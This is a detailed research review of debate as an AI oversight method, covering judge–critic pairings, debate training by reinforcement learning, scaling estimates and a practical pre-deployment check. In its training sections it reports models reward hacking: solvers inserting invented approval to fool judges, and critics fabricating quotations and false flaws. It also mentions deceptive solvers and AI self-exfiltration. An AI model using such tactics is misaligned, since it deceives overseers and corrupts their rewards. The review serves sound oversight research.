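| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The score with one critique barely changed, so the benefit depended on how well the judge did without it. About half of the 14-point gain for this pairing came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse when it heard only one side, and the team considers 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. With the larger judge and simpler instructions, full debate was only 1.9 points better than consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the smaller judge with one critique did better than the larger judge with the answer alone.

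### Why two pairings gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate successful pairings of critic and judge from unsuccessful ones. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

To test whether the critic was better, the team compared its macro-F1 with that of a judge shown only the answer. In both pairings without a gain, the two scores were almost the same. This suggests that the critic has to check answers better than the judge does. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough, because that was true of the models in all five pairings, which solved 60 to 74% of problems and scored 76 to 91% as checkers.

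The team reviewed the judges' explanations for correct verdicts to see whether they had worked through the problem themselves. The three judges that gained from debate had done so in at least 88% of cases in both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. After a critic had spoken, these two judges more often reported its opinion instead of working through the problem.

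A developer can measure both conditions before using debate, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether failing only one would prevent a gain. Those pairings also used less capable models. The online summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the result as a threshold in the judge's capability, but their paper argues that a judge's raw capability doesn't predict which pairings gain. On code, the only judge that gained was also the best of the three at solving the problems, so those results fit either explanation.

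In the pairings where the critic helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic after hearing it. If the critic were trustworthy, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The judge is there in case the critic isn't trustworthy, but these critics were not trained with rewards for misleading anyone. The study therefore doesn't show whether a judge who benefits from an honest critic would also resist a dishonest one.

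The quality of the answer key also affects the results. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. They noticed that judges often accepted a plausible argument when both participants were wrong. The later paper attributes part of the poor result to faulty tests in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. An automated review found problems in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that gives ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

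Code and grid puzzles are also unusually easy to check, because one clear counterexample can prove an answer wrong. A research note from November 2026 found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting deliberately flawed research.

### How wide the gap can be

The experiments with hidden texts also fit the conditions that Elasky's team found. Hiding the story from the judge guarantees that the debaters know something it doesn't, and verified quotations give the judge evidence it can trust. Elsewhere, the debaters' advantage has to come from knowledge or reasoning, and the judge has to follow that reasoning well enough to check it. A larger gap in ability between the debaters and the judge gives the debaters more to contribute but also makes checking harder.

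In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as this gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and separate ratings for judging and debating. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. One likely reason is that the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one.

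The team then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% in three other oversight games, such as finding backdoors in code. Debate's apparent lead comes mostly from the rules, because a judge who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, so an estimate of 51.7% means the judge is providing almost no oversight.

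The 400-point figure is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study spanned only 274 points. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, and they instructed their debaters to argue for a side instead of training them to debate. The general finding that oversight weakens as the gap widens is more reliable than the exact numbers.

When debate works poorly, a stronger judge should help if the current one can't follow or check the arguments, as was probably the case for Gemma 7B. Sometimes the developer needs a better critic instead. In Elasky's Qwen pairing, the smaller judge was already about as accurate as the critic, and replacing it with a larger model barely changed the debate score. Khan's human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater had missed the best evidence.

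## Experiments that train models by debate

In all of these experiments, the judge's verdict did not change the debaters. When the verdict is used as a reward, training moves the debaters towards whatever wins with that judge, which might be better evidence or a better trick. Only a few teams have tested which it is.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described one of the first attempts to train models by debate in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Two copies of Claude 2 debated the same kind of story questions as in the NYU studies, before a judge who couldn't read the story. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's points. The debater whose answer the judge preferred received a reward, and the other received an equal penalty.

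The team trained the judge at the same time as the debaters, using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

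In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. They used Llama3-8B, a small open model, as the debater and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They had first trained the judge on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. For each speech, the debater wrote two versions, and the system continued the debate to its end from each one. Training then made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

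Two rounds of this training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers. A consultant trained in the same way also became more convincing, but its judge did not become more accurate.

To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen's team compared four things the judge could read:

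| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| one consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| a case for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| a case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| a debate, in which each side also sees the other's case and replies | 77% |

Most of the gain came from letting the judge compare two cases, and debates without replies gave equally accurate verdicts. But having an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of the judge they trained with.

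Both studies assigned each debater an answer to defend, so even a fully trained debater argued for the wrong answer half the time. This setup can show whether the judge improves, but not whether the model itself gives better answers, which is what a developer wants from training.

### How DeepMind trained a solver and a critic

The study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 measures this directly. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic on competition maths problems, and it can reason in private before writing in either role. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. It rules only on whether the solver's final answer is right, and it votes eight times to divide the reward between solver and critic.

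On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out test problems. The solver starts slightly below this level and soon surpasses it.

The team had to train two roles, solver and critic, in one model. For each problem, the system picks one turn at random and generates everything before it once. It then generates several versions of that turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Comparing the verdicts shows which version worked best, and only the chosen turn affects the update. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver and half trains the critic.

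Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

To see what the critic contributed, the researchers compared the debate runs with two other kinds of run. In the first, ordinary RLAIF, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the second, a program checked the final answer against an answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The second kind gives a rough ceiling on performance because every reward is correct. In the debate and RLAIF runs, the researchers used the key only to measure progress.

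### How reward can rise while the judge gets worse

To detect reward hacking, the team tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects.

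Suppose a solver gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later, the solver is no better at maths but sounds more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, while the MCC falls to 0.29.

In the runs without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

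### Closing 45% of the gap

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| answer key | 77.3% |

Training with the answer key scored 4.7 points higher than training with the judge alone. Adding a critic gained 2.1 of those points, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

That percentage is much less certain than it looks. The team ran the answer-key version only once. Based on the published confidence bounds, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

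The results after the peak matter more than the two-point gain. To get 72.6% from the judge-only run, a developer has to stop training at the peak, which the researchers could find only by checking the answer key. Without a key, a developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising while the model gets worse. With a critic, stopping late does little harm. Kenton's team also considers this the more important result in practice.

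The plateau is also relevant to Irving's worry that debaters might forget how to catch lies and fall into cycles. The team matched solvers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. Solvers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%, with no clear cycles after that. This is a good sign, although the critic could write only 100 words in this setup.

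### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the solver learned to write the judge's approval into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions included such approval by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the solver's steps.

In one example, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks in how many different orders the secretary could type the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first, so that only the set of letters from 1 to 7 still on the pile could vary, and it answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before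 lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. This run had no critic, but the solver padded its solution with invented reactions, including a remark that the critic "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

No comparable habit appeared in the debate runs, though the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic's most successful tactic was to point out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified. In one problem, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic replied that the sum can't take this value, because the equation behind it would then have one real root instead of the three it needs. The judge checked the claim and correctly ruled against the solver.

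The critic also learned to raise quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. It made up objections to correct solutions too. When the solver correctly found both values of x in a problem about geometric sequences, the critic claimed the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

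Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Training led to the same behaviour whether the instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution as strongly as it could. A developer therefore can't rely on instructions to keep a critic honest when the reward favours something else.

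### A weaker judge

The team then took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, the solver very quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting the solver reply had made no difference.

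An extra turn can therefore partly make up for a weak judge. The judge's MCC was lower than in the main experiment but fell at a similar rate, so the team suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in capitals. The solver's replies also used capitals and accusations. The critic easily swayed the judge when the solver didn't reply, but a reply seemed to bring the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

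### Models with instructions to deceive

In another set of runs, the solver's instructions were to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed them, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training overrode these instructions. With or without a critic, the solver eventually became about as accurate as in the normal runs. The critic again kept the judge reliable for longer. According to the team, getting the answer right was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

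The researchers also tried telling both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to train away. A model that had learned in earlier training to deceive, or one that deliberately avoided certain strategies (exploration hacking), might behave differently.

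### Simpler remedies that failed

The team tried several other changes, and none of them reduced reward hacking:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The solver learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The solver had to write short, numbered steps that were easy to check. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.
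- **Allowing draws.** In preliminary runs, debates that could end in a draw did no better than having no critic.
- **A fixed critic.** Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn also did no better than having no critic, so the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Reward hacking got worse with less training data. When the solver trained on a fifth of the problems, its accuracy on new problems fell more than its ability to persuade the judge. The researchers think this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Reward hacking is therefore likely to appear sooner when a developer has few training tasks.

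They also tested whether the critic could do better if its reward depended on the truth. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a critic that can recognise an error may still fail to get the judge to act on it.

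### Why the critic needs a word limit

The main result depends on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. In the accompanying blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They think players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

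The rules favour the critic because it reads the solution before choosing its objection, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection. In the main experiment, the critic also has the last word. Even with a limit, it used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

The team can tolerate some of this because the developer discards the critic's part, and the finished model gives only the solver's first answer. The post compares the critic to a defence attorney, who has to argue a case whatever the facts. A critic that lies may still serve its purpose if the solver's answers become more accurate.

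But a word limit restricts good arguments along with bad ones. A critic with 100 words can point out a wrong sign or a missing case but may not be able to explain a subtle error in a long argument. The judge would then reward the flawed solution. Kenton and colleagues see this as a drawback and would like a less restrictive way to balance the game.

### What debate training costs

Debate needs more training steps than ordinary RLAIF to reach its peak. To keep training stable, the team used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch improved the solver. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share one set of weights, but giving each role its own model would double the memory needed. Debate also makes the code more complex and reinforcement learning harder to run in general.

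Small experiments can still be cheap. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study in which another team trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B through a cloud service. One run of 100 steps, each with 512 debates, cost about $250 at the time, so testing four versions three times each would cost about $3,000.

### When the critic fools the judge

The Qwen experiment had a similar design but a less reassuring result. Its solver and critic worked on problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. But the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In the longer of two debate formats, they deteriorated sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

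The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve even while the judge rejects most of its correct answers, because training compares each answer with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more than average, so the model becomes more likely to produce them, though the training signal is weak.

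The team ran each version once and put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The result is therefore better evidence of how a critic can go wrong than of how much debate helps.

### When training the critic adds nothing

The research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), its researchers imitated training without updating any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and scored every combination. The researchers could select the solutions that scored highest, the critiques that lowered those scores most, or both. Picking the best of ten simulated a modest amount of training.

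The experiment used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, a small-scale case of reward hacking. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three types of question.

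In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest one mostly didn't. A developer who can't train a critic could try this first, since it takes only a few more model calls per solution. (The full experiment was far more expensive, at about $500 per question.)

Better critics did help on some programming questions, where they found a specific input on which the program failed. One of the group's examples also shows that the judge may check very little. The program was meant to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. According to the winning critique, for a line of three points with the walk starting in the middle, the right answer was 4 and the program's answer was 6. The program was indeed wrong, but the right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end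 and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. After reading the critique, the judge gave the program no chance of being correct.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | maths the model still had to learn | easier maths the model had largely mastered | code, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Judge | reasons first, votes eight times | much smaller model in the main runs | gives a one-word verdict |
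| Optimisation | full reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning on a smaller scale | best of ten |
| Room for the critic | 50 to 150 words | up to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words | one to three paragraphs |
| Main finding | judge stays reliable, accuracy holds | accuracy rises, critic fools the judge | critic helps, optimising it doesn't |

The first two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. When Kenton's team removed the word limit, its critic also fooled the judge, so the limit is the most obvious explanation for the difference. The judge's strength probably matters too. When the Qwen team repeated its experiment with a stronger judge, the critic took longer to mislead it, and Kenton's critic bluffed more successfully against the weakened judge.

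Accuracy rose in the Qwen experiment but collapsed in Kenton's runs without a limit, and this difference is harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already do most of the maths, and think this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Such a model may mainly need to learn to fit a good solution into a short space, and a weak reward might be enough for that. Learning new maths probably requires a more reliable reward.

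Kenton's team and Arcadia Alignment disagree about whether a fixed critic is good enough, possibly because they used different amounts of optimisation. When the best of ten solutions is picked for a single question, the solver can't learn a trick and reuse it on the next question. Over a long training run, it can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit the critic like any other fixed part of the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks of this kind, and that a trained critic might become useful only with harder questions or more optimisation. Its critics also couldn't reason in private, so they sometimes listed several errors that weren't there before they reached a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

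Kenton's team tried fixed critics only in preliminary runs, so it is still unclear when a critic needs training. A useful next experiment would be to train the same solver once against a fixed critic and once against a critic that is also learning, with the same judge and word limit. Both runs would need to be long enough that a solver trained without a critic would start reward hacking.

### Tasks without an answer key

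All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could check the results. Debate is most useful for judging work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or a long summary, and findings on mathematics may not carry over to it.

The most practical difficulty is choosing the word limit. Kenton's team could see that accuracy collapsed without a limit because it had the true answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would see the critic winning almost every debate but couldn't easily tell whether the solutions were bad or the critic was fooling the judge. A limit that works for maths could also be far too short for a critique of a research plan.

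The judge would also find it harder to check objections. A judge can test a false objection to a calculation by redoing the calculation, but may have no equivalent check when a critic says that a report overlooks an important consideration. The quibbles that rarely won a majority in maths could then become a winning strategy.

Maths may make debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was right. If the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right, which could mean solving the whole problem. Finding the faulty step would be enough on a task where sound reasoning is itself the goal.

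Kenton and colleagues suggest next training smaller models on such tasks and measuring the results with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. This would detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but a trick that also fooled the stronger model would look like an improvement.

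## What has to be built and checked before a first debate run

A single debate requires only a question, two prompts and a person to read the result. Finding out whether the debate helped takes more preparation, and training on its outcome takes even more.

| Part | What exists | What a new task needs | Waits on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | public sets in maths, code, science and reading | tasks of the kind the developer cares about | – |
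| Test questions with known answers | the same public sets, some with faulty answers | expert answers or planted errors | the questions |
| Debater models and prompts | commercial and open models, published prompts | a definition of what counts as an error | draft rules |
| Rules and length limits | several tested formats | a format and a limit that suit the arguments | pilot debates |
| Judge instructions | published prompts | a standard of correctness, tested on the chosen judge | the choice of judge |
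| Judge model checked against people | capable models | human verdicts on a sample of debates | debates under fixed rules |
| Software that runs and logs debates | public code | a way to load the tasks and check evidence | – |
| Two-player reinforcement learning | published descriptions, cloud training services | rewards, penalties and monitoring for both roles | everything above |

Inference-time debate needs everything except the last row. If a person judges every debate, it doesn't need a checked judge model either.

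Debate training needs all eight parts, and more of some of them. It uses many questions, and the developer has to hold some back for testing. Kenton and colleagues held back half. They also needed rules for careless output that a human reader would overlook. If a player's private reasoning wasn't in the required format, the player received −1 in place of its whole reward. A fair comparison also takes more than one run per method, so they pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

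### Questions and answer keys

The questions have to be hard enough that the judge needs help and easy enough that the debaters can provide it. Few public question sets stay in that range for long. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the NYU and Anthropic work, presented GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scientists from other fields mostly get them wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. GPT-4 with web search scored 39%, so Bowman thought the models of the time weren't good enough to debate these questions. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that models had nearly solved many of the sets they considered, and that many others had unreliable answers.

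A developer can also make a test from its own documents by hiding them from the judge. Another talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes experiments that did this with stories. But Bowman pointed out that a long enough debate ends up quoting the entire text, and that a judge with internet access may look it up.

A faulty answer key hurts debate more than it hurts a lone judge, because the critic can win by truthfully pointing out that a good program will fail a bad test. One task in BigCodeBench, the programming set with many faulty tests, involved three files whose names all became "txt" after cleaning. The test required all three to keep that name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names, the judge rightly accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. Elasky's team changed the instructions or tests for 768 of the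 1,140 tasks and dropped four. AI reviewers found many of the faults by reading debate transcripts, so pilot debates can help correct the answer key.

The answer key also has to cover what the judge is deciding. In trial debates on maths, one solver reached the right number through an unproven step, and the critic let the step pass. A key with only the number would count this as a success.

### Debaters and rules

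Most of the work in writing debater prompts is deciding what the debaters should argue about. Elasky's team told both sides to argue only about whether a program gives correct output, not its speed, and to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem. For a debate about a literature review, the developer would have to decide whether leaving out a relevant study is an error or a matter of judgement.

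Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift from their assigned sides towards the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a consistent general view of the topic. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges favoured whoever spoke second.

The debate rules can matter as much as the model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) compared ordinary debate with a cooperative format on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, using only questions on which two models gave different answers and at least one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and each could switch to the other's answer. Judges were right 49.2%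 of the time after debate and 62.1% after the cooperative format.

The gain from the cooperative rules is easiest to see with a judge who can only guess between two answers. In debate, that judge is right half the time. Suppose that under the cooperative rules both models end up right in 40% of cases, both end up wrong in 15%, and they still disagree in 45%. A judge who accepts any answer they agree on and guesses otherwise is then right in 62.5% of cases (40% plus half of 45%).

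This doesn't make the cooperative format a replacement for debate. When both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge sees no dispute to warn of the error. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, which a developer worried about dishonest models can't assume. Their result is a good reason to pilot more than one set of rules. The pilot should also include several length limits.

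### The judge

Judge instructions don't transfer reliably between models. When Elasky's team removed the warnings and checking steps from its judge prompt, a Qwen judge did better on one-sided formats, but gpt-oss-20B did worse in every format, by 2.4 to 6.9 points. Software could also read only 87% of gpt-oss-20B's debate verdicts, down from over 99%, so formatting errors probably caused some of the loss. A developer who changes the judge model should retest the instructions.

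The judge's instructions also set the standard of proof. Kenton's judge had to reject a solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, partly because the solver might cite theorems that don't exist. A judge of policy reports would need a comparable rule about sources.

To check a judge model against people, the developer gives both the same transcripts and compares their verdicts. A model that accepts every answer can still have high overall agreement if people accepted most of them, so the developer should compare verdicts separately for the answers people accepted and those they rejected. People also make mistakes, so using questions with known answers lets the developer see who was right when the person and the model disagree.

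Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Carro's team tried panels of three and seven model judges, some told to hold a false belief. The larger panels were not significantly more accurate. Forcing three copies of a model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

### Public code and what it leaves out

Samuel Arnesen wrote the software for the NYU self-play study he ran with colleagues, and later researchers have built on it. Elasky's team extended the debate-running code to programming problems and grid puzzles, and published the result with the prompts, saved outputs and a record of each run. A developer can try a new judge on saved debates without paying to run them again. Carro and colleagues have released their code and data. Khan and colleagues published a script that runs a small version of their story experiment in six formats.

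*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides a Python package called SOlib for comparing debate with other oversight methods. The user writes a short class that sets out who speaks when, then runs it with any models on questions with known answers.

The package doesn't rank methods by how often the judge is right, because a judge who always trusted the AI could score well. SOlib instead runs each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

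ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A higher ASD means that honesty earns the AI a bigger advantage.

In the trial, the researchers used a variant of this score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small, and the trial covered only 100 school maths questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

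SOlib measures what a judge would reward but doesn't train anything. It relies on models that can imitate honest and dishonest behaviour on request, and a model that has learned to deceive might do it more skilfully than one imitating deception. It also averages over questions, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that one piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI to copy itself out of a developer's control.

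The largest gap in the public material is the training system that produced the most encouraging result. Kenton's team published its prompts and described how it divided training between solver and critic, but its maths questions and reinforcement learning algorithm are proprietary. A developer would have to reproduce the balance between the two roles with a different algorithm.

### A check before use

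Elasky and colleagues recommend checking a small set of tasks with known answers before using debate to produce rewards. Their two conditions were that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must verify what the critic claims. A developer could test both as follows:

1. Collect about 200 tasks with reliable answers and have the solver attempt them. The sample needs plenty of wrong solutions.
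2. Ask the judge and the critic separately whether each solution is right, and compare their macro-F1 scores.
3. Show the judge the critic's opening message and ask for a new verdict with reasons.
4. Read some of the reasons to see whether the judge worked through the problem.
5. Compare the judge's scores with and without the critique.

The last step measures the benefit directly, and the earlier steps help explain a poor result. If the critic is no better than the judge, the developer should find a better critic or do without one. If the critic is better but the judge only repeats the critic's claims, the developer should change the judge or its instructions. If the critic is better, the judge does more than repeat its claims, and the score rises, a larger trial makes sense.

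Two of Elasky's transcripts show what to look for in step 4. In one, a program had to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that were too small. For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program allowed 3. The judge worked out the minimum again, made up a test that neither debater had used, and rejected the program. In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrote a table that looked like a check of the program, but it included a special case for 0 that the program didn't contain. The judge then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

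Elasky's team used Claude Opus to label the judges' behaviour and didn't compare the labels with a person's. A developer should have its own staff read at least a few dozen transcripts.

With a sample of 200 tasks, a study would reliably detect only gains of about 7 to 10 points or more. The study used 976 programming problems, enough to reliably detect gains of about 3 to 5 points.

The check also gives little evidence of how the judge would handle a dishonest critic, so the developer should add a round in which the critic tries to mislead the judge. Kenton's team published a suitable prompt, which instructs the critic to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in right ones. If an untrained critic with these instructions often misleads the judge, training with that judge is risky.

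### Checking without an answer key

The check needs known answers, but debate is meant for tasks that have none. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone with correct answers for the training tasks would use them directly as the reward. A couple of hundred answers are too few to use that way but enough for a check, so the problem is manageable if experts can settle a small sample of the tasks and more serious if nobody can.

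One substitute is to plant errors. Pallavi Sudhir's team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate plausible mistakes in a maths problem, write at least three wrong solutions, and remove anything that would give them away, such as a skipped step or an odd style. The same approach could put a hidden flaw into a research plan. This approach tests only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, and the original plan may have flaws of its own.

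Another substitute is a similar task with known answers, but results may not carry over. In Elasky's study, the critic objected to a correct solution in about 1 to 2% of debates on grid puzzles and 3 to 11% of debates on code. The two tasks used different models, so the task may explain only part of the difference. Bowman planned to train judges on questions with known answers and then move them to harder ones. He called it "a big open question" whether their skill would transfer.

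A developer can always read the judge's reasons on the real task, because that part of the check doesn't require an answer key. For the parts that do, a bad result on a similar task is more informative than a good one. A judge that can't check a critic's claims about a short program is unlikely to be able to check claims about a long research plan, but a judge that succeeds with the program may still fail with the plan.

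### An illustrative budget

The following example assumes 10,000 debates, 20 minutes for a person to judge each one, and eight votes when a model judges:

| Item | Per debate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every debate | 20 minutes | about 3,300 hours |
| People judge 5% of debates | 20 minutes for each of 500 | about 170 hours |
| Model calls without a critic | 1 solution + 8 votes = 9 | 90,000 |
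| Model calls with a critic | 1 solution + 1 critique + 8 votes = 10 | 100,000 |
| Model calls with a critic and a reply | 11 | 110,000 |

Ten people could judge the 5% sample in about two working days, or everything in about eight weeks. At the roughly £17 an hour that Carro's debate judges received, the sample would cost about £2,800 and judging everything about £57,000.

A sample of 500 debates gives a good overall estimate of how often the judge model agrees with people. If they agree 85% of the time, the margin of error is about 3 points. But if people reject only 100 of the 500 answers, the margin for those 100 is about 7 points. Agreement on rejected answers matters most because rewarding a wrong answer does the most harm, so the developer should include extra debates about doubtful answers in the sample.

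Most of the cost comes from the votes, and a critic adds only one call in ten. In Elasky's programming experiment with the larger Qwen models, a critique and one verdict cost about 2 cents. On grid puzzles with Claude Opus, they cost 76 cents. At the price of a single verdict, seven more votes would raise these costs to at least 13 cents and $3.77 per debate, or about $1,300 and $38,000 for 10,000 debates, not counting the solutions. One vote per debate is enough for a first trial.

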